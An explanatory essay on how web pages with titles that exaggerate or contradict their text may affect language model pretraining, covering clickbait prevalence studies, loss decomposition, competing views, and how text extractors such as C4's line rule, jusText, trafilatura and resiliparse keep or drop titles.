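# Training language models on web pages whose titles misdescribe their content

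## Titles, page text and the ways they disagree

Large language models get most of their training text from web pages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in crawled text. Many of these pages have titles that exaggerate, withhold or contradict their content. A model trained on them might store the false titles as facts, pick up the habit of claiming more than its evidence supports, or learn which sources to discount. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by training two models on the same pages and varying only whether the titles fit, so any answer has to rely on related research.

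An invented example is a page titled "Coffee prevents migraine, study finds". Its text describes a clinic that asked 40 patients to keep headache diaries for six weeks. Patients who drank coffee every day recorded four attacks on average, and the others recorded five. Nobody told the patients what to drink. Near the end, the lead researcher warns that the difference may be due to chance.

The title is the short text that names the page. On a real page, it can be the HTML title tag, which browsers show on the tab, the headline printed above the article, or both where they agree. The body is the main text without the title, menus and advertisements. A title-body mismatch occurs when the title states or promises something the body does not support, as on the coffee page.

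Clickbait titles are written to win clicks, often by withholding information or exaggerating. They often misdescribe the page too, but not always. Researchers disagree about what counts as clickbait. Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click*, would limit the term to titles that deliberately leave out information to make readers curious. By that definition the coffee title is not clickbait, because it states its conclusion, even though that conclusion is wrong.

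### Five kinds of mismatch

A withholding title leaves out the fact that a reader would click to learn. *Incongruent Headlines* (Chesney, Liakata and colleagues, 2017) takes a stock example from Facebook: "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet". Whether such a title mismatches its page depends on whether the page supplies the missing fact. Mordecki and colleagues give two examples from the news. One title was a question about whether COVID-19 vaccination would be mandatory, but the article reported that Peru's president had not addressed the matter. The other was an invitation to find out the day's price of Argentina's unofficial dollar, and the article gave it, 145 pesos. Both titles are clickbait, but only the first mismatches its page.

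Exaggeration is harder to spot because the title and body are about the same thing. Chesney and colleagues discuss the headline "Air pollution now leading cause of lung cancer" from the Express, a British newspaper. The article quoted a cancer researcher who called outdoor air pollution "a leading environmental cause of cancer deaths". The headline dropped "environmental", which widened the claim to all causes, and "a", which led readers to take air pollution as the single leading cause. The same article quoted another source who said that smoking matters much more.

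Respectable outlets do this too. In 2017 Volvo announced that every car it launched from 2019 would have an electric motor, but many of those cars would also have a petrol or diesel engine. Reuters wrote that Volvo would "go all electric", as did Volvo in the headline of its own press release.

A title contradicts the body when the two cannot both be right. Google's help page *Influencing your title links in search results* describes a university page with "2020 admissions criteria" in its title tag and "2021 admissions criteria" in large print on the page. Somebody updated the page and forgot the tag. A good deal of mismatch on the web probably comes from similar oversights rather than from clickbait.

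A page's text is off-topic when it covers a different subject from its title. *BaitWatcher* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows an article headed "You Wouldn't Believe What Happens If You Do Yoga", whose text advertises a beginners' yoga course and never mentions the effects of yoga. A program that looked only for shared vocabulary would pass the page because "yoga" appears in both the title and the text. Google's help page gives an innocent example, a shop page whose title always lists teddy bears and polar bears while the stock changes.

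Sometimes the page is fine and the copy of it is at fault. Imagine "Why the bridge fell" followed by two paragraphs and an invitation to subscribe. The explanation exists, but it never reaches the training text. Most public training sets start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages, and how often its copies stop short depends on the cause:

- Common Crawl stores each file only up to a size limit. Nagel and Vaughan, who work there, reported that raising the limit from 1 to 5 mebibytes cut the share of truncated HTML pages from 2.2% to 0.04%. Older crawls keep their old gaps.
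- Paywalls cut less than one might expect. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes an investigation by The Atlantic, which found that many news sites send the whole article and then hide it with code that runs in the browser. Common Crawl's software never runs that code, so it keeps the full text. Common Crawl's director disputes the article more broadly: Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, says that it makes several false and misleading claims. Where a site sends only the opening paragraphs to non-subscribers, the body does stay short.
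- The crawl can also attach the wrong title. Common Crawl lists an error in its own metadata, which from 2013 to 2024 recorded the last title element in a page's HTML instead of the first.

### What next-token training does with a title

In pretraining, a page reaches the model as one string of tokens. If the title has survived the conversion to plain text, it usually comes ahead of the body. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure charges it the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. The sum of these charges is the loss, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. For a page that starts with its title, the loss splits exactly in two:

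loss = −log p(title) − log p(body | title)

This is the chain rule of probability. The title term is the loss from predicting the title without any of the body, and the body term is the loss from predicting the body given the title.

The body term is far longer. In the collection of South Korean news that Park and colleagues assembled, the average headline has 13.7 tokens and the average body 514, so about 2.6% of the predictions on a typical article concern the title. (Their tokens are whole words and a modern model's are often smaller, but the proportion should not change much.)

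Suppose that ten pages in a crawl have titles of the form "X prevents Y, study finds", and that seven of the ten bodies describe a weak study like the one about coffee. A model that treats such titles as reliable might give a weak study a probability of 0.1, and its average loss on this one guess would be 2.37 bits per page. A model that gives a weak study its true share, 0.7, has an average loss of 0.88 bits, which is the lowest possible. The body term therefore pushes the model towards learning how bodies actually relate to titles, including any pattern of mismatch that it can pick up.

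The title term may work against the term for the page text. It rewards the model for giving the string "Coffee prevents migraine" a high probability, and nothing later on the page changes that reward. Both terms act on the same parameters, and the formula alone doesn't determine which matters more when somebody later asks the model whether coffee prevents migraine.

Headline writing is the reverse task. There the model has the body and must produce the title, so the relevant quantity is p(title | body). The two directions are connected, since

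p(title | body) = p(title) × p(body | title) / p(body)

and a perfect model of whole pages would therefore imply a perfect model of how people title them. Real models are not perfect, and pretraining on pages that open with their titles never scores the model on the reverse direction. Training a model on pairs of articles and headlines does score it, directly, and each mismatched pair is then a worked example of writing a title that the article does not support. Results from headline-writing models are good evidence about that kind of training. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, where the title comes first.

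### Four standards for a claim

The coffee page also serves to separate four words that are easy to run together.

A text entails a claim if a reader can infer from the text that the claim is true. The body of the coffee page entails that the coffee drinkers in the clinic recorded fewer attacks on average, but not that coffee prevents migraine. Entailment is a good test for exaggerated and contradictory titles, but it is little use for withholding titles, because "find out here its price today" makes hardly any claim to test.

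Faithfulness is agreement between what a model writes and the source it was given, whether or not the source is true. In a summary of the coffee article, "coffee drinkers recorded fewer attacks" is faithful to the body, while "coffee prevents migraine" is not. But if the source includes the title, the second summary agrees with the title and goes beyond the body, so the grader has to decide which part counts.

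Factuality is agreement between what a model writes and the world. If a large, careful trial later finds that coffee prevents migraine, the summary "coffee prevents migraine" is factual but still unfaithful to the page's body text. If instead the clinic mixed up its diaries and the coffee drinkers had more attacks, the faithful summary is false.

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It is measured over many claims, and about nine in ten of those to which a well-calibrated model gives 90% should be true. A single false claim held at 90%, such as "coffee prevents migraine", therefore doesn't show that a model is badly calibrated. A model that had absorbed the claims of many such titles would be badly calibrated, because it would be overconfident on the topics where titles overstate what their pages say.

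### How common clickbait is

*Interrupted time series analysis of clickbait on worldwide news websites, 2016-2023* (McCutcheon and Brogly, 2024) measures clickbait on news pages that Common Crawl collected on Tuesdays and Fridays between September 2016 and June 2023. McCutcheon and Brogly extracted the links and headings of three words or more and scored each from 0 to 1 with a clickbait detector. This gave them 451,033,388 texts from 26,212 sites, mostly in English.

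The detector classifies text by its wording, using 38 features described in McCutcheon's later master's thesis, *Large-Scale News Headline Quality Analysis*. They include counts of pronouns and named entities, words like "this" that refer to something withheld, and the length of the text. Pronoun counts alone are enough to classify about 73% of test examples correctly, and the version used on the crawl reached 93% with all the features.

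The mean clickbait score was 0.327, which is an average of scores and not the share of headlines that are clickbait. The median was 0.257, which the study takes as a sign that news sites mostly use ordinary headline style.

McCutcheon and Brogly then averaged the scores by day, giving 708 daily averages, and looked for changes around five events. For three of them (the World Health Organization's declaration of a COVID-19 emergency, its declaration of a pandemic, and the 2020 US election), the average had been drifting down beforehand and drifted up afterwards. The average did not jump on the day of any of the five events. They found no significant change around the 2016 US election or the launch of ChatGPT, but the data included only about two months before that election and seven months after the launch.

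The changes are tiny. Subtracting the earlier decline from the later rise leaves an increase of at most 0.00002 a day, or less than 0.01 over a year. The three events all fall within ten months of 2020, so the three results may well reflect the same change in trend. Whatever its cause, that change seems unlikely to matter to a model trained on the whole archive.

The thesis repeats the exercise on 7.4 million texts from Canadian sites and finds a lower mean, 0.26. McCutcheon suggests that Canadian outlets may use less clickbait and that the smaller sample may explain part of the difference. Some of the Canadian texts were in French, a language the detector was not trained on.

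Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025) found a much higher figure in Croatia. For *What Makes You CLIC*, they sampled headlines published between 2000 and 2024 by mainstream and fringe outlets, without singling out sites known for clickbait. Five volunteers labelled each of 3,000 headlines. Removing duplicates and scraping debris left 2,907, of which the volunteers had marked 1,536 (52.84%) as clickbait. The share stayed near half across the whole period.

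These volunteers often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. Mordecki and colleagues used a narrower definition and a list of rules for awkward cases, and reached 0.825 on 3,500 Spanish-language tweets. The measured amount of clickbait depends a good deal on what labellers are told to look for, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions about Croatia by comparing the Croatian half with the Common Crawl mean.

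### Why clickbait counts do not measure mismatch

Neither study examined article text. McCutcheon's thesis leaves it out because of the scale of the data, and treats clickbait detection as a matter of style. The Croatian volunteers were deliberately shown only headlines, since that is how many readers encounter the news. Anđelić and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot assess how a headline relates to its article, and that headlines which are "sensationalized but ultimately accurate" may be mislabeled.

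Judging a headline by its style can cause errors in both directions. The Argentine dollar headline is clickbait, but its article delivers what it promises. The air pollution headline is not supported by its article, but a detector trained on style would probably let it through because it has no teasing pronoun or "you won't believe". Chesney and colleagues' main argument is that a headline that misrepresents its article need not have any recognisable style, and that the only way to find one is to read the article too.

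Another problem with the Common Crawl figure is that much of the text McCutcheon and Brogly scored was link text, which appears on one page and describes another. Some navigation links also met the three-word minimum. A headline can count many times in the average if a site links to it from many of its pages or content farms copy it.

Search engines routinely compare titles with pages. Google (2021) reported that its results displayed a page's own title element about 87% of the time. The other 13% are not all mismatches, since they include pages whose title is empty, missing, or the same as that of every other page on the site. The 87% presumably includes many exaggerated titles.

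### Datasets that do compare title and body

A separate line of research trains programs to detect headlines that do not match their articles. Its main difficulty has always been finding enough mismatched pairs. Clickbait datasets are of limited help, even when they include the article. *Click It or Leave It* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026) draws on four public English datasets, some of which include the article body. Their labels record whether the title baits the reader or what answer it withheld, but not whether the body supports the title.

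The Fake News Challenge, a 2017 competition, released about 50,000 pairs of headlines and articles, with labels for whether the article agrees with the headline, disagrees with it, discusses it or is unrelated. Chesney and colleagues examined part of the set and judged it unsuitable for studying misleading headlines. The unrelated pairs appeared to be randomly shuffled, and disagreement was too strong a standard because a headline can exaggerate an article without contradicting it.

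Researchers began to create mismatched articles deliberately. In *Detecting Incongruity Between News Headline and Body Text*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2018) collected nearly all the news published in South Korea over almost two years and inserted paragraphs from one article into another, so that part of the text no longer belonged with the headline. Their training set had 1.7 million examples, half of them altered this way. Lee, Jang and Kim (2026) report in *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Approach for Detecting Low-Quality Documents* that insertion made the altered articles longer, so a program could score well by checking length. They describe how later teams swapped paragraphs between similar articles, and then swapped whole bodies between articles that journalists had filed under the same subject code.

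Programs do well on such data. The best single model of Yoon and colleagues was right 90.4% of the time, and Lee and colleagues report 92% on a set with swapped bodies. But all of these manufactured pairs are off-topic, so a high score on them is no reason to expect that a program would catch the Express headline, where the fault was two missing words.

Yoon and colleagues also tried their models on 232,261 real news articles from early 2018. They first read random samples but found too few incongruent headlines for an evaluation, so they checked the articles that the model scored highest instead. All of the top 25 had incongruent headlines, as did 82% of the top 250.

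That failed sampling is the closest any of this work comes to measuring how often headlines misdescribe articles in ordinary news, and it suggests the rate is low. It deserves only modest weight because the paper does not say how many articles the team read and the news came from one country. The definition also covered only headlines whose claims were unrelated to the story or distinct from it, so readers may have let plain exaggeration pass. Some builders of headline-writing datasets have used a stricter test, checking whether the article entails its headline, and unsupported titles may be much easier to find by that standard.

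## Three views of what misleading titles do to a model

Researchers have not argued directly about misleading titles in pretraining, but their work on related problems supports three views of what such titles do to a model. On the bad-lesson view, a mismatched page is wrong supervision, and a model trained on unsupported claims learns to make them. On the context view, the page is mostly harmless, because a model can learn how clickbait sites write without writing that way elsewhere. On the data-quality view, the pairing of title and text matters little, and the damage comes from poor text in general and from repeated false claims. These views are reconstructions, and some of the researchers cited below might well object to having their arguments applied to titles.

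### The bad-lesson view

This view comes from people who train models to write headlines. In the usual task based on Gigaword, a large collection of English news, the model receives an article's first sentence and has to produce the headline. Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, noticed that even the best model of the time added details of its own, such as a month that the source never mentioned. They suspected the training data. Many headlines rely on facts from further down the article, so no model could derive them from the first sentence, and one trained on such pairs may have "learned to be untruthful". (They went on to test this by filtering the pairs.)

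Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, explain why ordinary training would have this effect. Log loss, −log p, grows without limit as the probability p that the model gives a headline approaches zero, so training pushes the model to give some probability to every headline in the data, however badly it fits. Some of those headlines make claims that the source does not support, and the loss does not distinguish them from accurate ones. The model will therefore sometimes make unsupported claims in the headlines it writes.

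Kang and Hashimoto give the example of a headline about a Microsoft software upgrade that ends with "Thursday", although the source sentence names no day. A model that gives "Thursday" a high probability in that headline must also invent days for other stories. They checked 300 Gigaword titles by hand and found that 35% needed facts that the source did not contain. If a model cannot predict which stories will get an extra fact, it minimizes its loss by giving extra facts a probability of 35%, and about 35% of the headlines it samples will contain them.

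Bad pairs can also spoil what a model learns from good ones. Suppose 80% of the data points are near 0 and 20% are near 10, and the model has to describe them all with a single bell curve. The curve with the lowest log loss peaks at 2, where there are almost no data points, so even the model's most likely output is wrong. Kang and Hashimoto use a similar illustration to argue that a small share of invalid examples can do a lot of harm.

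*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about summaries. When the human-written summaries in a training set go beyond their sources, a model learns that summarizing involves some invention.

All of this concerns models that produce a short text from a longer one, but in pretraining the title usually comes first. The bad-lesson view applies to pretraining only if a model also learns to pair bold claims with weak evidence when a bold title precedes the evidence, and if it carries that habit over to other writing, such as answers to questions. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither follows from the argument about log loss.

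The bell curve's trouble comes from having only one peak. A model with two peaks could fit the good and invalid examples separately. Kang and Hashimoto propose a loss that ignores the worst-fitting examples, but they note that a model designed to capture the invalid ones would also work. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) takes an approach close to the second. It estimates how far each training text departs from its source and treats the result as a "hallucination knob", a setting that can be changed when the model writes. On the context view, a large language model learns such a setting unaided, from clues on the page.

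### The context view

The simplest argument for this view is that titles are short. Matsumaru and colleagues found that they make up about 2% of the words in Gigaword, close to the share in South Korean news. Unsupported titles are harder to predict, so they contribute more than their share of the loss. In Kang and Hashimoto's data, their loss was about 1.7 times that of supported titles, but titles would still account for only a small part of the total. However, a title can matter if a claim appears nowhere else, so the shortness of titles isn't enough to establish this view.

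In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines an encyclopedia with three kinds of contributor. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they conflict. The encyclopedia contradicts itself, but each article has a single author. To predict an article's next sentence well, a model has to infer what kind of author wrote the sentences so far. Andreas concludes that a model trained on such a collection represents the beliefs of the author it is imitating at the time, and that there is no reason to expect it to hold one overall belief about any proposition.

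On this account, "Coffee prevents migraine, study finds" tells a model something about the page it is reading, and perhaps nothing about coffee.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculate what a model gains by recognising unreliable text. In their simplified world, each text contains two statements. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that uses the first statement to work out which kind of text it is reading can predict the second one better. When there are very many possible answers, the average saving in bits is

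H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit if half the texts are correct and 0.47 bits if nine in ten are. Training therefore rewards a model for tracking reliability, even though nobody labels the texts as true or false.

This would work only if real sources were recognisable. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that they are. They hypothesise that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model groups these sources into a "persona" it can recognise even on topics where it has never seen a particular source. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to finished chatbots. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.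 If so, a model could be trained on a great deal of clickbait without its assistant character imitating it.

This is a good argument, but it fits title-body mismatch poorly. Ravfogel and colleagues assume that the statements in a text are true or false together. On the coffee page, the title is wrong and the text is accurate, so if a model kept a single reliability score for the page, the score would be wrong for one or the other. The model would need to learn that sites of this sort exaggerate in their titles but report accurately in the text. Next-token training rewards learning this, but how well models learn it is a separate question.

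The evidence that false statements cluster in real articles is also thin. Ravfogel and colleagues use a collection of news articles in which annotators labelled whether each event happened. About 2% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false", and by their figures the chance rises to about 4% if another event in the same article has that label. But the label covers events that an article itself reports as not having happened, so an accurate story about a cancelled summit would contain several.

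The persona idea can also support the bad-lesson view. Marks and colleagues predict that each example used in the later stage of training will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would write that response to that input. If the examples are headlines that overstate their articles, the character is someone who overstates things. So the same theory predicts that clickbait is fairly safe in pretraining but harmful when used to train an assistant.

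### The data-quality view

Supporters of this view could accept most of the other two views' claims about how models learn and still think that whether titles match their text is the wrong thing to worry about. The view combines two lines of work with different mechanisms, and either could be right without the other.

One view concerns how often a claim appears in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of false output, because large collections of text contain many factual errors and models may repeat them. On this view, a false title would do the same harm as the same sentence in the middle of an article or in a forum post. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, add that false statements can pull a model away from what it had learned if they recur often enough, even when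 they don't outnumber true ones. They call this "poisoning by repetition".

Accurate titles would not end false output either. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably never appear. A well-calibrated model has to leave some probability for those, and because the dates are not in its training data, it spreads that probability over plausible dates that are nearly all wrong. The rate of false output is therefore close to the monofact rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once, even if the training data contains no errors. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. By comparison, false titles might be a minor source of error.

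The other line of research is about the general character of the text. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) propose that continued pretraining on junk web text does lasting harm to a model's abilities, and they test this on posts from the social network X. One of their definitions of junk covers short, very popular posts. The other covers posts with superficial topics, such as conspiracy theories or exaggerated claims, and an attention-seeking style, which includes clickbait language. Neither definition depends on whether a title matches its body. Xing and colleagues limit their conclusions to X, so applying them to web pages is an extrapolation.

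Repetition may also weaken the protection that the context view offers. In Ravfogel and colleagues' simplified world, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often for its subject. If thousands of sites copy a false title and few publish the correction, a model that learned to identify truth by frequency would treat the title as true and the correction as suspect.

Some of this harm may not last. Kalai and colleagues note that training after pretraining reduces certain copied errors, including common misconceptions. This is more encouraging for well-known myths than for an obscure claim about coffee that nobody thought to check.

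### Where the views disagree

The three views are partly about different harms. The bad-lesson view is about a habit of overclaiming, while the data-quality view is about false facts and weakened abilities. A model could have both problems. The three views still lead to different predictions on six points.

| Disputed point | Bad-lesson view | Context view | Data-quality view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether titles reach the model | Removing titles from the training text removes most of the harm. | Removing them changes little, though clickbait sites become harder to recognise. | Removing them helps only with false claims that appear mainly in titles. |
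| Whether models imitate mismatch | A model trained on mismatched pages overclaims in all kinds of writing. | It overclaims when the prompt resembles a clickbait page, and rarely elsewhere. | It overclaims no more than a model trained on equally poor text with fitting titles. |
| Whether a correction in the body helps | It does not help, because the title still sets an example of overclaiming. | It helps a good deal, because the model learns what such titles are worth. | It helps only as far as it makes the truth more frequent in the data. |
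| Whether models discount sources | They discount them little, and false titles from poor sites do as much harm as any others. | They discount sites that have been unreliable, including on new topics. | They may discount them, but enough copies outweigh a bad source. |
| Whether filters catch such pages | Filters that judge style or general quality miss most of the harmful pages. | Whether they catch them makes little difference to how the model writes. | Filters that remove junk also remove much of the harm, even if they never compare title and body. |
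| Whether repetition matters more than mismatch | Many different mismatched pages do more harm than many copies of one. | Copies on one kind of site do little, and copies across many kinds do more. | The number of copies matters most, whether or not the titles fit the pages. |

None of the views predicts whether titles reach the model. That depends on the software that turns web pages into plain text. If this software usually drops titles, the bad-lesson view is mostly irrelevant to pretraining, though it would still apply to models trained to write headlines.

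The views differ most on pages whose text corrects the title. If the coffee article stated that coffee does not prevent migraine, the context view predicts that the model would learn from the contrast. On the bad-lesson view, this page would be at least as bad as the original, since the title now contradicts the text. On the data-quality view, the effect would be mixed, because the correction states the truth once but also puts "coffee" and "prevent migraine" together again.

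Researchers who agree that models could discount sources differ on how readily they do so. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, argue that models can learn to absorb more from text that shows signs of reliability. They also warn that models could mistake widespread, mutually consistent falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, for reliable text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, start from the less hopeful premise that models "process all content as equivalent samples", so they train models with each page's source address attached.

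Churina and colleagues agree with the bad-lesson view's prediction about filters, although the rest of their argument supports the data-quality view. They argue that existing filters screen for things like spam and toxicity and are not designed to detect a plausible sentence that contradicts an established fact. If they are right, filtering would remove junk but leave well-written falsehoods to accumulate.

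One might also try to trace a model's errors back to its training data. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorts false output into three types: the model garbles a fact that was correct in the training data, repeats something that was wrong in the data or taken out of context, or makes the claim up. Copying false titles would produce repeated errors, and a habit of overclaiming would mostly produce made-up claims. But the guesses about rare facts that Kalai and Vempala describe would also produce made-up claims, so such a claim is not enough to implicate bad titles. To separate the two causes, one would have to train models on the same articles with fitting and with misleading titles, keep the number of times each fact appears constant, and compare how often the models make claims up.

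## Whether titles survive the conversion of pages into training text

Whether a misleading title reaches a model in pretraining depends on the text extractor, the program that turns a page's HTML into text for training. The extractors behind most recent public training sets drop the title tag but often keep the headline shown on the page, so models still see many titles. The people who build training sets rarely report what happened to titles, and much of what follows comes from the extractors' manuals and code.

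Suppose the coffee page belongs to an invented site called Daily Health. The head of its HTML, which browsers don't display on the page, holds the title tag, "Coffee prevents migraine, study finds | Daily Health". The visible part contains, in order, a menu, the headline "Coffee prevents migraine, study finds", the article, and a footer. The article has one section heading, "What the diaries showed". Every extractor should remove the menu and footer. It is less obvious whether the headline belongs to the article, and extractors differ in how they treat it.

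### Common Crawl's own plain text

Common Crawl publishes each crawl as full HTML, metadata, and plain text, known as WET. According to Skeptric's blog post *Extracing Text, Metadata and Data from Common Crawl*, the WET version contains the page's title as well as its text. If so, the claim about coffee appears twice, once from the title tag and once from the headline. WET text also includes more menus and other clutter than the output of the extractors described below.

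The metadata file lists titles separately, so a team could use it to restore titles to pages that had lost them. Until 2024 this would have given some pages the wrong title, because of the error that made Common Crawl record a page's last title element. *WAT Title bug report* (Waksmunski, 2024) gives the example of a food-industry news site whose recorded title was "Linkedin", the label of an icon near the bottom of the page.

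Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond a Single Extractor* that three well-known training sets, C4, RedPajama and Dolma, started from WET text. The Google researchers who made C4 for their T5 models then applied a rule that matters a great deal for titles. They "only retained lines that ended in a terminal punctuation mark" (original paper, quoted in Freeburg 2026, *The Announcement Carries the Cue*), such as a period, question mark or exclamation mark.

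Here is what the rule does to three possible headlines for the coffee page:

- "Coffee prevents migraine, study finds" ends in a letter, so the rule removes it.
- "Could your morning coffee be the reason you no longer get migraines?" ends in a question mark and stays.
- "You won't believe what this everyday drink does to your migraines!" ends in an exclamation mark and stays.

C4 also drops lines of only a few words, so it would remove "Migraine cured!" It keeps the article's sentences in all three cases because they end in periods. With the ordinary headline, C4 removes the false claim and leaves an accurate report of a weak study. With either of the others, the training text still includes a title that the article doesn't support. C4 always removes the copy from the title tag, because it ends in "Daily Health" without end punctuation.

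The rule could therefore make clickbait titles rarer in C4 while increasing their share of the titles that remain. Suppose 30 of 100 pages have clickbait titles. Only five of the 100 titles end in a question mark or exclamation mark, and four of those five are clickbait. The rule would keep only those five, so the number of clickbait titles would fall from 30 to four, but their share would rise from 30% to 80%.

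This is an inference from the rule, with invented numbers. Nobody seems to have counted the titles that survive in C4. Some headings do end in periods, as one of Freeburg's own results shows, and C4's rule would keep them. Freeburg's claim that the rule "discards every heading, because headings do not end in periods" is therefore too strong. Freeburg built a heading detector that works almost like C4's rule in reverse, flagging short lines that do not end as prose does. It found only 4 of the 141 chapter headings in *Moby-Dick*, because a heading like "CHAPTER 1. Loomings." ends in a period and passes for a sentence.

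### jusText

Most later teams ran their own extractor on the original HTML. The teams behind the Pile, an open training set from 2020, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset both used jusText. It cuts a page into blocks and classifies each as content or clutter by its length and its share of links and stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "you". jusText aims to keep "mainly text containing full sentences", according to its *Heuristic based boilerplate removal tool*.

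Headlines do badly on such tests because they are short and often leave out words like "the" and "of". jusText therefore has a special rule that keeps a short heading if a good block of text follows closely enough. The default maximum distance is 200 characters, according to NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.justext*, a manual page for a toolkit that includes jusText. The coffee headline is directly above the first paragraph, so it should stay. If a long photo caption and a note about the author came between them, jusText might remove it. Section headings should survive more often, since they are usually right above a paragraph. jusText almost certainly removes the title tag, which is outside the visible text.

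jusText may not always follow its documented rule. In *Preprocessing of header blocks*, a user report on GitHub, jojennin (2022) states that version 3.0.0 did not treat headings as the documentation describes. It is hard to tell from this report how many headlines a dataset made with jusText contains.

### Trafilatura

FineWeb and RefinedWeb, two large public datasets, use text extracted by trafilatura, a tool aimed at articles and blog posts. Trafilatura's *Python usage* describes the default output as plain text without metadata, and the source code shows that the title is written above the text only if the user turns on a metadata setting. Freeburg reports that FineWeb's builders left trafilatura in its default plain-text mode, so FineWeb very probably lacks title tags.

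Trafilatura processes the headline separately. It first searches the HTML for the container that holds the main text, using a list of common patterns. It then removes parts that look like clutter and copies out the remaining paragraphs, lists, quotations and headings. A headline inside the container survives on its own line, but many sites put the headline in a banner above the container, where Trafilatura can miss it. Section headings survive unless they come at the end of the text. An optional stricter mode also deletes headings that consist mostly of links, which could remove the headlines on the many blogs where each headline links to its own page.

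When this process yields fewer than 250 characters, the program runs a rescue pass over the whole page. That pass collects paragraphs, quotations, code and tables, but not headings, so a headline missed the first time is still left out. Very short pages are often teasers that lack the content their titles describe. Some of them will reach a training set as the teaser text alone, without the title.

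Turning the metadata setting on can cause its own problems. The engineering notes in *246*, which compare several extraction methods, record that trafilatura sometimes cut titles of the form "a-b" down to "a". This is useful when "b" is the name of the site, but it would also turn "Coffee prevents migraine - or does it?" into "Coffee prevents migraine", making an accurate title false. The notes add that the title often appeared in the text as well, so a model would read it twice. Trafilatura's *Troubleshooting* also describes an option that discards any page without a title, a web address or a date. With that option, a page can be dropped for lacking a title even if titles are never included in the training text.

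### Resiliparse

DCLM, a public dataset and testbed for comparing training data, uses the program resiliparse mainly because it is fast. Freeburg reports that resiliparse ran eight times faster than trafilatura and that models trained on either program's output were equally good.

Resiliparse's manual page, *HTML2Text*, gives an example in which the headline survives but the title tag doesn't. The sample page has the title tag "Foo", a menu, the headline "foo", a short paragraph and a footer. With the setting that DCLM uses, which keeps only the main content, the output starts with the lower-case "foo" and omits the title tag, menu and footer. Section headings tend to survive too, and the DCLM paper mentions section titles among the extra text that resiliparse keeps. The coffee page would therefore probably enter DCLM with its false headline if it passed the later filters.

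Small additions can change this. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse* describes a version of resiliparse that requires a stopword density of at least 0.32 by default. If the program tests each line separately, as seems likely, it will treat the three coffee headlines much as C4 does, though the two rules are unrelated. It would remove the plain false claim, "Coffee prevents migraine, study finds", which contains no stopwords. It would keep the clickbait question and exclamation, because about half the words in each are stopwords.

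| Route | Title tag | Headline | Section headings | Datasets that started this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl's WET text | Probably stays | Stays | Stay | RedPajama, Dolma |
| WET text with C4's line rule | Goes, unless it ends in a punctuation mark | Same | Same | C4 |
| jusText | Almost certainly goes | Stays if good text follows closely | Usually stay | The Pile, Nemotron-CC |
| Trafilatura | Goes by default | Stays if it is inside the main container | Stay, unless they come last | RefinedWeb, FineWeb |
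| Resiliparse | Goes | Stays | Stay | DCLM |

Teams often run further filters on the extracted text, and those can remove more lines or whole pages.

### How much the choice of extractor changes

Li and colleagues measured how much the choice among these three programs changes a training set. They extracted text from the same crawled pages with each program, then ran all three versions through DCLM's filtering and deduplication. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one.

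Extractors differ in which sites they preserve, as well as which individual pages. In 7.6% of web domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for at least 80% of those pages. A team that uses a different extractor can therefore lose most of a site without meaning to. If some of those sites specialise in misleading titles, the choice of extractor affects how many such titles a model is trained on, even among extractors that keep headlines.

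Combining the surviving pages from resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText gave up to 71% more tokens than resiliparse alone, with similar benchmark scores. Part of that gain comes from a looser quality threshold for trafilatura and jusText. With the same threshold for all three, the gain was 46% (565 billion tokens against 386 billion). Another round of removing near-duplicates reduced the 71% gain to 58%.

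Li and colleagues explain that these leftover near-duplicates can arise when two sites publish the same article and one copy survives through one extractor and the other through another. One copy might have kept its headline and the other lost it, so a model trained on the combined set would read the article both with and without its headline.

Li and colleagues did not measure titles, but their results suggest that ordinary benchmarks would be a poor way to detect missing ones. General scores hardly reflected a large difference in how the extractors handled tables. On standard language tests, resiliparse and trafilatura averaged 28.3 and 28.6 over three runs each. But when the researchers trained models on pages full of tables and asked questions about tables, resiliparse scored 11.9, trafilatura scored 3.7, and jusText, which generally deletes tables, scored 1.6.

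### Whether models use the headings they see

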